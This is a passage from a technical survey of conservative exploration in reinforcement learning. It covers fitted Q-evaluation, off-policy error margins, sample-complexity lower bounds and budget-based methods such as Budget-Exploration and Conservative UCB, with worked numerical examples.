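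If we subtract the bonus β_t from the target, as Li, Shi and colleagues do for their lower table, the estimate becomes a lower bound on Q^π. The proof is the same with V^π in place of V*, but π must be fixed before the data arrive, because the bound on the sampling noise applies to a single function that does not depend on the data.

An exploring Q-learner doesn't meet this requirement. Its policy changes constantly, and it discards each transition after one use, so it would have no old data to fill a table for a new policy. The learner could choose its candidates in advance and keep a table for each, but the tables for S candidates would take as much memory as the full set of transition probabilities. Otherwise, it must store its transitions and go through them again for every new candidate.

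### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) is the batch form of this idea. It takes an archive of N transitions (s_i, a_i, r_i, s′_i), a target policy π and a class G of functions, such as linear functions of known features or neural networks of a given size. Suppose again that rewards and transition probabilities are the same at every step, so that the whole archive serves every step. FQE starts from Q̂_{H+1} = 0 and solves one regression problem for each step, from h = H back to h = 1:

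Q̂_h = the function g in G that minimises Σ_i [ g(s_i, a_i) − r_i − Σ_a′ π_{h+1}(a′ | s′_i) Q̂_{h+1}(s′_i, a′) ]²

The policy's estimated value is Ĵ(π) = Σ_a π_1(a | s_1) Q̂_1(s_1, a). A regression predicts the average of its targets, which here is the right side of the Bellman equation for Q^π with Q̂_{h+1} in place of the unknown Q^π_{h+1}. A new candidate policy changes the targets, so it needs a new fit at all H steps.

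FQE can use data that importance sampling discards. Suppose a random policy with two actions per step collected ten-step episodes, and the actions do not affect which states come next. Only one episode in 1,024 matches a deterministic candidate policy at every step, but half of the transitions at each step match it, and FQE uses all of those. FQE loses this advantage in the combination lock, where the learner reaches the later states only through the right sequence of actions. Only one random episode in 1,024 contains the candidate's last step, so FQE has no more usable data than importance sampling.

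### A computable margin for linear MDPs

For a conservative learner, FQE is useful only if it comes with a valid error margin. Such a margin exists for linear MDPs, where

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′)

The learner knows the d features in φ(s, a) but not the vectors θ and μ(s′). For any function v of the next state, the expected target is

r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = φ(s, a)·[ θ + Σ_s′ μ(s′) v(s′) ]

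This is linear in the features for any v, so every Q^π is linear, and so is the average target in each FQE regression, even when Q̂_{h+1} is inaccurate.

Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, derived a margin that the learner can calculate from its archive. Let Λ = λI + Σ_i φ(s_i, a_i)φ(s_i, a_i)^⊤, where λ > 0 is a small constant that keeps the regression stable. Let ν̂_h be the average feature vector that the fitted estimates predict for step h under π. If feature vectors have length at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

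|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ B Σ_h (H − h + 1) √(ν̂_h^⊤ Λ^{−1} ν̂_h)

B = √(2λ) ω + 2√(2d ln(1 + N/(λd)) ln(3N²H/δ)) + (4/3) ln(3N²H/δ)

Here ω is the length of the longest weight vector whose predictions all lie between 0 and 1. The square root in the first line is small if the archive contains many transitions with features like those π would encounter. The learner can subtract the margin from Ĵ(π) and use the result in CUCBVI's test. The theorem holds even if a learner adapts its behaviour as it collects the transitions, so it avoids the independence assumption that weakens COPTIMIST's proof.

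The margin is very wide. Suppose there are ten combinations of state and action, each with its own feature, the archive contains all of them equally often, and π visits one definite combination at each of five steps. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, a million transitions give a margin of 10.6, more than twice the highest possible return, and reducing the margin to 0.2 takes about seven billion transitions. The real error is probably much smaller. Duan and Wang also prove an error bound for independent episodes, and its leading term is more than 200 times smaller than the margin in this example. That bound can't replace the margin, because it depends on properties of the true environment that the learner does not know.

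The theorem also covers only one policy, fixed in advance, whereas a conservative learner chooses its candidate after looking at the archive. The usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of policies the learner could have chosen. For a list of a million policies, this widens the margin in the example by only about 15 percent. The margin widens much more if the learner can choose any policy that assigns one action to each state. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, note that there are A^S such policies, so the logarithm of their number, S ln A, grows with the number of states. The extra factor of √S in CUCBVI is a similar penalty.

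### A fitted Q-function can also be a model

If every state-action pair has its own feature and λ = 0, each regression in FQE averages the targets for each pair. In the two-step example, the value for "go" is the fraction of visits that led to w, multiplied by the average reward for b in w, plus the corresponding term for u. CUCBVI would do the same calculation with its estimated transition probabilities before subtracting its bonuses.

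Duan and Wang prove that the two approaches agree for all linear functions. Running FQE with the penalty λ gives the same number as estimating the transitions by

p̂(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)^⊤ Λ^{−1} Σ_{i: s′_i = s′} φ(s_i, a_i)

and calculating π's value from p̂ and a fitted reward function. The values p̂(s′ | s, a) need not be proper probabilities, and some may be negative, but the two policy estimates are identical. *Optimal Estimation of Off-Policy Policy Gradient via Double Fitted Iteration* (2022) extends the result to estimates of how a policy's value changes with its parameters.

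Linear FQE is therefore model-free only in the sense that it never writes p̂ down. It can work with a d × d matrix that predicts the next average features from the current ones:

M̂^π = Λ^{−1} Σ_i φ(s_i, a_i) [ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′_i) φ(s′_i, a′) ]^⊤

This matrix is small, but it depends on what π would do in each recorded next state, so the learner must recompute it from the archive for each new policy.

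Because of this equality, linear FQE is still subject to the restriction that led Daoudi and colleagues to avoid models. Its guarantee holds in linear MDPs, another restricted case, and the features must be good enough to predict both rewards and the relevant effects of each transition.

### Coverage depends on features

Duan and Wang show that, for large archives, the smallest achievable error is roughly of order

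H² √((1 + χ²)/N)

where χ² measures the mismatch between the data and the states and actions π would visit, but only as far as functions in the class can detect it. Good features can make this mismatch much smaller than the importance weights would suggest, since data from one state also inform the learner about others with similar features.

The estimate can be poor even when the data cover all the relevant states. In an example by Duan and Wang, the data contain a good state and a bad state equally often. Under the data-collecting policy, the average features are (z, 1 − z) in the good state and (1 − z, z) in the bad one, while under the target policy they are (1, 0) and (0, 1). This mismatch multiplies the error by √(1 + 1/(2z − 1)²), which is 2.2 for z = 0.75 and 50 for z = 0.51. At z = 0.5, the two states have the same average features in the data, so no amount of data is enough to estimate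 how much each is worth under the target policy.

Exploration has to provide the missing data. *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (Mhammedi, Block and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm, VoX, that builds a set of policies which together reach nearly every reachable state reasonably often. The paper uses "low-rank MDP" for the harder problem in which the learner must also discover the features. VoX doesn't estimate the next-state vectors μ, and the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the number of states, although it grows like d^13 or faster. VoX explores for coverage and ignores rewards, so a conservative learner would usually need a budget to run its policies.

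### When the function class is not linear

Outside linear MDPs, a natural minimum requirement is realizability, which means that the class G contains Q^π_h at every step. FQE needs more than this, because its regressions use fitted functions, not Q^π itself. The standard additional assumption is completeness under the policy's Bellman operator. For every function f in G, the function

(T^π f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) f(s′, a′) ]

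must also belong to G. Without completeness, a regression may have no function that fits its average target, so an error remains even with unlimited data and passes to the previous step. With completeness and good coverage, FQE needs an amount of data that is polynomial in the horizon and the size of the class, and does not depend on the number of states.

Tkachuk and colleagues give a small example of a function class that is realizable but not complete. In one state, the action "up" earns 1, while "down" earns 0.5 and leads to a state worth another 0.5. Both actions have a total value of 1, so a single feature that is equal for both can represent their Q-values exactly. Suppose a fitted function gives the later state a value of 0 instead of 0.5. The targets become 1 for "up" and 0.5 for "down", and no function in the class can fit them because any function of that feature gives both actions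 the same value.

Realizability can still support a valid lower bound if the learner considers all plausible Q-functions instead of fitting just one. Xie and colleagues proposed such a method, Bellman-consistent pessimism, for offline reinforcement learning in 2021. Adapted to episodes, the method evaluates a policy π by testing each sequence f_1, …, f_H from the class. The learner forms the FQE targets from f_{h+1} and compares the squared error of f_h on these targets with the smallest error that any function in the class achieves on them. If the difference is larger than sampling noise could explain, the learner discards the sequence. The pessimistic estimate of J(π) is the lowest value that any remaining sequence gives to π in s_1.

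If the class contains Q^π, then Q^π passes this test with high probability, because Q^π_h is the average of the targets formed from Q^π_{h+1}. The lowest value among the functions that pass is then no higher than J(π). If the learner chooses a policy after seeing the data, it must widen the noise allowance to cover all the policies it might choose.

Completeness affects how tight this bound is. If no function in the class fits the targets formed from a wrong f_{h+1}, a poor f_h can pass the test because the alternatives are no better. Such functions can have very low values, which make the estimate too pessimistic. Poor coverage has the same effect, because the test can't rule out errors in states missing from the archive. In both cases the bound is still valid if the class contains Q^π, but otherwise it may be wrong.

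### Why realizability and good features are not enough

No algorithm can, in general, get tight estimates from realizability alone. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples, even if every policy has a linear Q-function and the data cover all the feature directions equally well.

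Their construction uses m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. In an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next step's special state, and the second leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same number. A special state always leads to the next special state. Ordinary states give no reward until the last step, when each gives 1 or −1 with mean r_0. The special states give fixed rewards, all zero if r_0 is zero.

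For the first action, the m ordinary states have m perpendicular feature vectors of length 1. The special state's feature vector is the sum of these vectors divided by √m, so it also has length 1. The first action has the same value, x, in all the ordinary states because it always leads to the same special state. A linear Q-function must therefore give the special state the value mx/√m = √m x. Since x is the value of the next special state, each step back towards the start multiplies the value by √m. The special states' fixed rewards make the true values follow this pattern.

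Every episode starts in the first special state, so every policy has the value r_0 m^(H/2). Suppose d = 8 and H = 10, so m = 4. Then every policy is worth 0 if r_0 = 0 and 1 if r_0 = 1/1,024. The dataset contains only ordinary states, so the learner has to use the final rewards to tell these two cases apart. Those rewards are positive 50 percent of the time in the first case and 50.05 percent in the second, so telling them apart takes on the order of 4^10, or about a million, samples of the final reward. With d = 20, it takes about ten billion.

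A valid pessimistic estimate must stay at or below zero until the learner has this much data, because the true value could be zero. But a learner that could run even one episode would see the difference, because with m = 4 the first special state gives a reward of 0.5 in one case and 0 in the other. In conservative exploration, all episodes start in s_1, including those played with the baseline, so this dataset could not arise. Wang and colleagues also prove a second exponential lower bound for data collected by a fixed policy, although it assumes a weaker form of linear realizability.

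Completeness avoids the problem, and so does a small enough difference between the data and the target policy. Wang and colleagues measure this difference by factors C_1, …, C_H, each at least 1. The factor for a step is large if π's next actions have features that are rare in the data. Their bound on the squared error contains the product of these factors. If each is 1.1, the product is 2.6 for ten steps but 2.6 × 10^12 for 300. A small mismatch at every step can therefore make the bound too large to be useful over a long episode, a problem importance sampling shares.

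Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that realizability can be insufficient even in episodes of only three steps. They assume concentrability, which is stronger than good coverage of the features. It requires that no policy visits any state and action at a given step more than C_0 times as often as they occur in the data. Even under this assumption, the amount of data needed can grow with the number of states, which makes accurate evaluation infeasible in very large environments. A second version of their result covers data that come from an actual policy.

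### What whole trajectories add

Tkachuk and colleagues narrow the gap by assuming linear Q-functions for all policies and using trajectory data. In their earlier example, completeness fails in a state where the choice of action does not affect the total reward, so they skip such states. To form a regression target, the learner follows the recorded trajectory, adding up rewards until it reaches a state where the choice matters, and then adds the target policy's estimated value at that state. With the right states skipped, the modified problem behaves like a linear MDP and FQE works. This requires trajectories rather than separate transitions because the learner needs to know what happened after each skipped state.

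If the learner skips every state in which the actions' values never differ by more than some α′, the policy's value changes by at most Hα′. The learner does not know which states these are, so it considers all skipping rules of a certain form, each described by on the order of Hd² numbers up to logarithmic factors, and runs FQE for each. It discards rules whose estimates are too uncertain given the data. Among the rest, it chooses the rule for which skipping appears to change the target policy's choices least, measured by the estimated values of those choices.

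The resulting estimate is within ε of J(π) with high probability after about C_0^5 H^7 d³/ε² trajectories, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With C_0 = 10, H = 5, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is almost 10^15 trajectories. Tkachuk and colleagues also know of no computationally efficient way to search over the skipping rules.

The following table compares the known results for evaluating one policy. "Covered" means concentrability holds, except in the second row, where it means the data cover all feature directions.

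| What the function class contains | Data | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every Bellman update of its own functions (completeness) | Transitions, covered | Polynomial |
| Q^π for all policies, linear | Transitions, features covered | Can be exponential in H |
| Q^π for all policies, not necessarily linear | Trajectories, covered | Can grow with the number of states |
| Q^π for the target policy only | Trajectories, covered | Can be exponential in H |
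| Q^π for all policies, linear | Trajectories, covered, known data-collecting policy | Polynomial |

The positive result in the last row does not yet apply to conservative exploration, because it assumes independent trajectories from a single policy, while an exploring learner keeps changing its policy. Cautious exploration also tends to make the concentrability coefficient C_0 large. As with the coefficient C* for LCB-Q, trying an action in only one episode out of ten makes C_0 at least 10, which contributes a factor of 100,000 to the bound.

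### A conservative DQN

Daoudi and colleagues tested FQE with neural networks, without trying to satisfy these theorems' assumptions. They used it to make a deep Q-network (DQN) conservative. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, trained on transitions stored in a replay memory. Its target still contains the maximum over actions, so the network estimates Q*.

In the conservative version, DQN therefore only proposes a policy, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes takes a random one. A separate FQE procedure evaluates this policy, including its random actions, on the replay memory, which initially contains transitions from the baseline. If the policy fails the cumulative test, the learner plays the baseline for the episode, and DQN continues to learn from the new data.

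Daoudi and colleagues get a pessimistic estimate from the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data. They run FQE on all n stored transitions to get an estimate v̂. They then draw n transitions from the memory with replacement, run FQE on this sample, and repeat the process several times. The pessimistic estimate is v̂ − q, where q is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of the differences between the new estimates and v̂. Each candidate therefore requires many runs of FQE before the learner can play an episode.

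They tried this on CartPole, a standard task in which the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The network had one layer of 64 hidden units, and the baseline came from a DQN stopped halfway through training. On average over three runs, ordinary DQN violated the constraint by a wide margin early in training. The conservative version stayed close to the baseline at first and then reached the maximum reward, with only a small loss in performance along the way.

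These results do not show that the constraint holds with a known probability. If every pessimistic estimate were valid, the test would enforce the cumulative constraint no matter how DQN chose its policies. But the bootstrap intervals are valid only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and only under conditions on the data and the function class. Nobody has shown that the networks in the experiment satisfy completeness or that their training finds the best fit. DQN's occasional random actions also don't guarantee low regret, as the combination lock shows.

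With little data, a bootstrap interval can be far too narrow. Suppose p = 0.3 in the two-step example, so "go, then b" is worth 0.7, below the floor of 0.72. After five visits to "go", there is a 17 percent chance that all five led to w. If they did, and b is known to earn 1 in w, FQE estimates the policy's value at 1. Every resample of those visits also contains only transitions to w, so the interval has zero width. A standard concentration bound for five observations would subtract about 0.55 at δ = 0.05, giving a pessimistic estimate of 0.45. Resampling also cannot reveal an error that all the fitted networks share.

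A learner that uses DQN could have a formal guarantee if it checked policies with a method that has valid margins. In a linear MDP with known features, for example, DQN could propose policies from a fixed list, and the learner could evaluate them by linear FQE with Duan and Wang's margin. The learner would then satisfy the cumulative constraint with high probability, even if DQN's own estimates were wrong. This guarantee would come from the stored data and the linear model implicit in FQE, and would not establish that DQN finds a good policy.

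### Conservative SAC and the tightening factor

For tasks with continuous actions, Daoudi and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. As in expected SARSA, the value network's target uses the current policy's action instead of a maximum, which makes SAC closer to policy evaluation than DQN is. However, SAC also adds a reward for random actions, and it still needs a way to measure the uncertainty in its value estimates.

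To get a pessimistic estimate, Daoudi and colleagues trained five evaluators on random subsets of the data, averaged their estimates, and subtracted λ times the standard deviation, where λ now controls the degree of caution. If the estimates are 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.07. The pessimistic estimate is then 0.83 with λ = 1 and 0.55 with λ = 5. No theorem gives the probability that the true value lies above this estimate.

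The experiments used two simulated robots, Cheetah and Hopper, with α = 0.2 and three runs each. The baselines again came from partly trained learners. Their values were also uncertain, so the test used an optimistic estimate of the baseline's value. The conservative learner satisfied the constraint most of the time, but the pessimistic estimates were sometimes still too high. This is a known problem when a learner trains value networks on their own predictions.

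To compensate, Daoudi and colleagues tightened the test to allow a loss of only α_r α instead of α, with α_r between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2 and α_r = 0.5, for example, the test would require 90 percent of the baseline's value to achieve 80 percent in practice. They report that the factor α_r was necessary for fully conservative behaviour in these environments. In some cases the conservative learner even improved faster than ordinary SAC, which they attribute to the useful data from the baseline.

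The tightening factor allows for some overestimation, but the learner does not know in advance how much there will be. Daoudi and colleagues chose λ = 5 for Cheetah and λ = 1 for Hopper, where the learner needed to explore more. On a new system, the user would have to choose both λ and α_r before the first exploratory episode, without the test runs that a simulator allows.

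## Meeting the cumulative constraint without evaluating untried policies

Reweighting, fitted Q-evaluation and model-based evaluation all estimate a candidate policy's reward before the learner runs it. But the cumulative constraint applies only to a total, so a learner can run bad policies if it has already collected enough reward beyond what the constraint requires to offset their combined losses. Q-learning's regret bound is a proven limit on these combined losses.

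### One budget for all the exploration

In *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Yang and colleagues show how to turn almost any learner with a regret bound into a conservative one. Suppose a learner plays n exploratory episodes. Its shortfall is the amount by which its policies together fall below the floor:

shortfall(n) = n(1 − α)J_b − [J(π_1) + … + J(π_n)]

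Each baseline episode adds αJ_b to the budget. A learner that first plays m baseline episodes satisfies the constraint as long as αJ_b m is at least shortfall(n) for every n.

The best policy exceeds the floor by Δ + αJ_b, where Δ = J* − J_b is the baseline's gap to the best policy. The shortfall is therefore the regret minus this amount for each episode:

shortfall(n) = Regret(n) − (Δ + αJ_b)n

Now suppose that, with high probability, the regret is at most B√n for every n. A square root minus a linear term has a maximum, so

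shortfall(n) ≤ B√n − (Δ + αJ_b)n ≤ B² / [4(Δ + αJ_b)]

and the learner needs at most

m = B² / [4αJ_b(Δ + αJ_b)]

baseline episodes, however long it runs. Yang and colleagues call the resulting algorithm Budget-Exploration. It plays the baseline m times and then lets the learner run freely, without testing any policy.

With B = 20 and the running example's values (J* = 1, J_b = 0.8, α = 0.1), the largest possible shortfall is 357, reached after about 1,276 exploratory episodes. Covering it takes 4,465 baseline episodes, which add 893 to the regret. After about 5,100 exploratory episodes, the returns from the learner's own policies make up the whole shortfall, even in the worst case.

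An earlier bandit algorithm from Wu and colleagues, BudgetFirst, also saves first and explores later, but it saves enough to cover the regret of the entire run. For a million episodes, that is 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 units, or 250,000 baseline episodes. This number grows like √K, so the constraint multiplies the regret instead of adding a fixed amount to it. BudgetFirst saves too much because its budget doesn't account for the fact that a learner whose regret grows slowly must eventually play policies well above the floor.

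The formula requires Δ, which the learner usually doesn't know. Setting Δ to zero is always safe because a smaller Δ only increases m. In the example, this raises the number of baseline episodes to 15,625. If the company is sure that some policy beats its baseline by at least 0.05, it needs 9,616 episodes.

### Applying the reduction to Q-learning

Yang and colleagues apply their theorem to a refined version of UCB-VI and to an algorithm for linear MDPs. The theorem applies to any learner with a suitable regret bound, but nobody seems to have published an application to Q-learning. The derivation below is therefore new and has not been peer reviewed.

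The reduction needs a regret bound that holds after every exploratory episode, because the shortfall peaks early. The theorem of Jin and colleagues bounds the regret for a run of fixed length, but nearly all of their proof already covers every episode. Its main lemma bounds the gap between the upper table U and Q* for all states, actions, steps and episodes at once. Only the sum of random errors from the next states is bounded just at the end of the run. Making that bound hold for every n up to K adds only a logarithm of K inside a square root.

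Jin and colleagues leave the constant in their bonus unspecified, so we also have to work out a value for B. Let ℓ = ln(4SAKH/δ).

1. After t visits to an entry, the weighted sampling noise is at most √(H³ℓ/t) by Hoeffding's inequality. A bonus with c = 1 is therefore large enough.
2. The noise and the accumulated bonuses together raise the entry above Q* by at most 3√(H³ℓ/t), apart from errors carried over from the next step.
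3. Over n episodes, the sum of 1/√t over all visits at one step is at most 2√(SAn). The errors introduced at that step therefore add up to at most 6√(H³SAℓn).
4. With the growth factor of 1 + 1/H per step described earlier, adding up all H steps multiplies the total by at most (e − 1)H, or about 1.72H.

The result is 10.3√(H⁵SAℓn). Rounding the constant up to 11 covers the smaller terms for H ≥ 2, so the reduction applies with

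B = 11√(H⁵SAℓ)

This is much larger than 20. With ten states, two actions, five steps, δ = 0.05 and K = 10 billion episodes, B is about 15,600 and the learner needs 2.7 billion baseline episodes. Its total regret is then guaranteed to be at most 1.87 billion, only slightly less than the 2 billion it would lose by always following the baseline. For K below about 2.6 billion, the formula gives more baseline episodes than the run contains.

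Part of this comes from allowing returns of up to H = 5 when the best policy earns only 1. If returns are known to be at most 1, the learner can use smaller starting values and bonuses, which divides B by H and reduces the number of baseline episodes to 108 million.

More refined versions of Q-learning have regret bounds of the form B√n + C, where C depends on n only through logarithms. Covering C takes another C/(αJ_b) baseline episodes. For Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, C is of order H⁶SA. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the square-root term in the example would require 28,000 baseline episodes and C would require 3.9 million, so the budget remains large despite the better long-run rate. The calculation also assumes that the algorithm's regret bound holds at every intermediate episode.

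The learner has to fix K in advance because K appears in the bonus, but it can safely overestimate K. Raising K from 10 billion to a trillion increases the number of baseline episodes from 2.7 billion to 3.1 billion.

Despite the large constants, Q-learning can satisfy the cumulative constraint with high probability and still have regret of order √T. It needs only its usual table and visit counts, so it is model-free even by Jin and colleagues' memory criterion. The learner ignores the baseline episodes when it updates its table. If it used them, U would stay above Q*, but the regret proof would have to control errors from episodes that the learner's own policies did not generate.

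### A test based on the rewards received

A fixed budget has to cover the worst case in the proof, even if the learner performs far better. The learner can avoid this by tracking the returns it receives.

Let G_j be the return of the j-th exploratory episode and R the highest possible return. Given everything that happened earlier, the expected value of G_j is J(π_j). The differences G_j − J(π_j) therefore form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each has mean zero given the past, even though the learner chooses each policy in response to earlier results. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every n up to K,

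J(π_1) + … + J(π_n) ≥ G_1 + … + G_n − D√n, where D = R√(ln(K/δ)/2)

Suppose the learner has played m baseline and n exploratory episodes, and write k = m + n + 1 for the next episode. It explores only if

mJ_b + max(0, G_1 + … + G_n − D√n) ≥ k(1 − α)J_b

and otherwise plays the baseline. The candidate policy gets no credit at all, and the learner doesn't look at it before running it.

In the running example, the learner plays nine baseline episodes before its first exploratory one. With R = 1, K = 1 million and δ = 0.05, D is about 2.9. If the exploratory episodes return 0.5 on average, none of their return counts towards the budget until the learner has played 34 of them, and until then each one requires nine baseline episodes. After that, part of their return counts.

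The test enforces the cumulative constraint for any learner, including one without a regret bound. It would give the conservative DQN of Daoudi and colleagues the guarantee that its bootstrap intervals could not provide. It requires a known limit on returns, non-negative rewards, a value or upper estimate for J_b, and episodes that all start afresh. If the learner never finds good policies, the test will keep sending it back to the baseline.

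A regret bound is needed only to show that the learner eventually stops using the baseline. Consider the last baseline episode. The test has just failed, the recorded returns are at most D√n below the policies' true values, and the test subtracted another D√n. If the learner's regret is at most B√n, the same quadratic argument as before gives

m ≤ 1/α + (B + 2D)² / [4αJ_b(Δ + αJ_b)]

The learner can run the test without knowing B or Δ. With B = 20, the test allows at most 7,438 baseline episodes, whereas the fixed schedule uses 4,465 if Δ is known and 15,625 if it isn't. If the learner's regret is actually only 2√n, the test's limit falls to 689, but a fixed schedule would still have to use the proven B.

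Counting no reward from untried policies adds only the term 1/α to this bound. In the example that term is ten episodes, so even a perfect estimate of each candidate's value could lower the bound by only about ten baseline episodes. The rest of the bound comes from the learner's regret and from uncertainty about policies it has already run. Because returns are noisy, the learner could need about 340 baseline episodes even if every exploratory policy were exactly as good as the baseline.

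Wu and colleagues use a similar test for adversarial bandits, in which an opponent may choose the rewards of every arm except the default one. Their "safe-playing strategy" adds up the rewards received so far and lets the bandit algorithm continue if the total would stay high enough even with no reward in the next round. The test has no term like D√n because the constraint applies to the rewards themselves and the default arm's reward is fixed. Their theorem guarantees that the learner stops using the default arm after on the order of (B/(αJ_b))² rounds, or about 62,500 with B = 20. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, which also constrains the rewards received, the added regret does not grow with the length of the run.

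Wu and colleagues show that a slightly stricter test is enough to meet an expected-value constraint that also averages over the learner's choice of policies. The learner replaces α with (α − δ)/(1 − δ) in the test. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the test allows a loss of 5.3 percent. Even if the learner earned nothing in the 5 percent of runs where the guarantee fails, its average would still meet the original 10 percent limit.

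### Conservative UCB

For bandits with random rewards, Wu and colleagues use estimates for each arm instead of the total reward. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, proposes the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. For each past play, it adds up the lower confidence bound of the arm played, then adds the proposed arm's lower bound. It plays the proposed arm if the total is at least the floor, and the default arm otherwise.

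The algorithm recalculates all the lower bounds in every round, so past plays can count for more as it collects more data on their arms. An untried arm has a lower bound of zero, so with α = 0.1 the algorithm first explores in round ten, the same round as with the return-based test.

With A alternative arms, the regret after n rounds is of order √(AnL) + AL/(αJ_b), where L grows logarithmically. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) later proved that when rewards are linear in known features, the constraint's contribution to the regret need not grow with time. This contribution is larger when α is small and smaller when the baseline is nearly optimal.

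Wu and colleagues simulated a default arm with mean reward 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as ordinary UCB. Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm that only controls the total at the end, had low regret but violated the constraint in early rounds.

Separate bounds for each arm can be less efficient than one bound on total returns. With 100 arms, each played equally often, the separate margins add up to about ten times the margin for the total. The difference is more serious in an MDP because the learner may play each policy only once, and so cannot estimate its value from repeated trials.

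Conservative UCB also has a variant that plays the arm with the highest lower bound when the optimistic choice fails the test. That arm is at least as good as the default if the bounds hold, although Wu and colleagues argue that the improvement is at most a constant factor. A Q-learner could do the same with a pessimistic table and its certified policy π̂. Once L_1(s_1) exceeds J_b, π̂ can replace the baseline in episodes where exploration fails the test, which would build up the budget faster.

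### LCBCE and its lower bounds

Yang and colleagues extend the idea behind Conservative UCB to MDPs in an algorithm called LCBCE (lower confidence bound for conservative exploration). It does not need to know Δ. Before each episode, the learner supplies a candidate policy and pessimistic estimates λ_j ≤ J(π_j) for this policy and all the exploratory policies it has already played. LCBCE runs the candidate if

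(number of baseline episodes) × αJ_b ≥ Σ_j [(1 − α)J_b − λ_j]

where the sum includes the candidate. The pseudocode in the paper states a different condition from the text, and it cannot be right. In the running example, it would let the learner run a first candidate with an estimated value of 0.5 before any budget exists, but would reject the same candidate after six baseline episodes.

If both the regret and the total looseness of the estimates, Σ_j [J(π_j) − λ_j], are of order C√n, then LCBCE's regret has the same order as Budget-Exploration's. Most of the derivation repeats the quadratic argument.

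The difficulty is in finding valid λ_j. For tables, Yang and colleagues take the recursion for UCB-VI's upper bounds and reverse the sign of the bonus. At every state, the resulting lower value is

L_h(s) = max over a of L_h(s, a)

Like Q-learning's lower table, this bounds the optimal value V*_h(s) and can be far above the value of the optimistic policy the learner plays.

Yang and colleagues argue by symmetry that the sums of the upper and lower bounds over all episodes are close. This limits how far the λ_j can fall below the true values, but does not prevent them from being too high. The excess credit can be as large as the learner's whole regret, since regret is the total difference between V* and the values of the policies it played. The general theorem for LCBCE remains valid, but these lower bounds do not satisfy its assumption.

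In the tabular case, the obvious correction is to replace the maximum with the action the learner's policy takes. The recursion is then essentially the same as CUCBVI's, and the narrower bonus of the refined UCB-VI is no longer enough by itself because it covers only V*.

The linear-MDP version has the same problem. It builds on LSVI-UCB, which fits a linear Q-function by regression at each step and adds a bonus for features that are rare in the data. The regression targets contain the largest upper value in the next state. Yang and colleagues again reverse the sign of the bonus but keep the maximum in the targets, so the result does not estimate the value of the policy played.

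The correction is harder here. The regression targets depend on earlier data, so the proof for LSVI-UCB needs an error bound that holds for every value function the algorithm could produce. The proof approximates these functions with a finite grid, which works because a small change in the fitted weights changes the maximum over actions only slightly. But when two actions have nearly equal upper values, a small change can switch the policy from one to the other. Their lower values may be far apart, so the grid argument no longer applies directly.

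The return-based test avoids both problems. LCBCE's proof uses only the sum of the estimates, and the total return minus D√n is a valid lower bound on the total value of past policies. If the test counts the next policy's value as zero, the learner achieves the regret that Yang and colleagues claim for tabular and linear MDPs, up to logarithmic factors and a term of order Δ/α, without knowing Δ. Budget-Exploration also avoids both problems, since it uses no lower bounds on individual policies.

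### Which model-free algorithm came first?

Daoudi and colleagues present COPTIMIST as the first provably efficient, conservative and model-free algorithm for policy optimisation in continuous problems with finite episodes. Even this restricted claim is doubtful, because *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* had already proposed an online model-free algorithm for conservative policy optimisation in March 2021 and given a result on its regret.

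Yang and colleagues' June 2021 work on conservative exploration in general also came earlier. Their Budget-Exploration with LSVI-UCB estimates no transition probabilities and allows infinitely many states. It is model-free only in the looser sense, because LSVI-UCB stores its past transitions and reuses them in every new regression. It also learns Q-values for a finite set of actions, so it is not a policy optimisation method in Daoudi and colleagues' sense.

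More importantly for Q-learning, the reduction needs no counterfactual estimates, so Daoudi and colleagues' reason for rejecting Q-learning does not apply to it.

### The lowest possible cost

Yang and colleagues also derive lower bounds on regret by running the quadratic argument in reverse. Suppose that for any unconstrained learner there is some environment in which its regret after n episodes is at least ξ√n. The exploratory episodes of a conservative learner also come from a learner of this kind. At n = ξ²/[4(Δ + αJ_b)²], its shortfall in the hard environment is at least ξ²/[4(Δ + αJ_b)]. Only baseline episodes can cover this, and each costs Δ in regret. Up to a constant factor, a conservative learner therefore has a worst-case regret of at least

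max( ξ√K, ξ²Δ / [αJ_b(Δ + αJ_b)] )

In tabular MDPs, ξ² is of order H³SA, and Budget-Exploration with the refined version of UCB-VI matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding term for CUCBVI contains S²AH⁵ instead of SAH³. In linear MDPs, a gap remains between the lower bound, which contains d²H³, and the upper bound, which contains d³H⁴.

The second term of the bound does not increase with K, so in a long enough run the constraint adds little to the bound compared with learning. But a very small α can still prevent exploration. If α is 1/K, for example, even a learner that always plays the baseline builds up only J_b of slack over the entire run, enough for about one bad episode.

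In the tabular setting of Yang and colleagues, choosing the baseline gives a fixed reward and immediately ends the episode, like "safe" in the two-step example. The learner therefore learns nothing about the rest of the MDP from baseline episodes. A company whose baseline visits many useful states may do better, although the bound still applies in the worst case.

### Comparison with counterfactual checks

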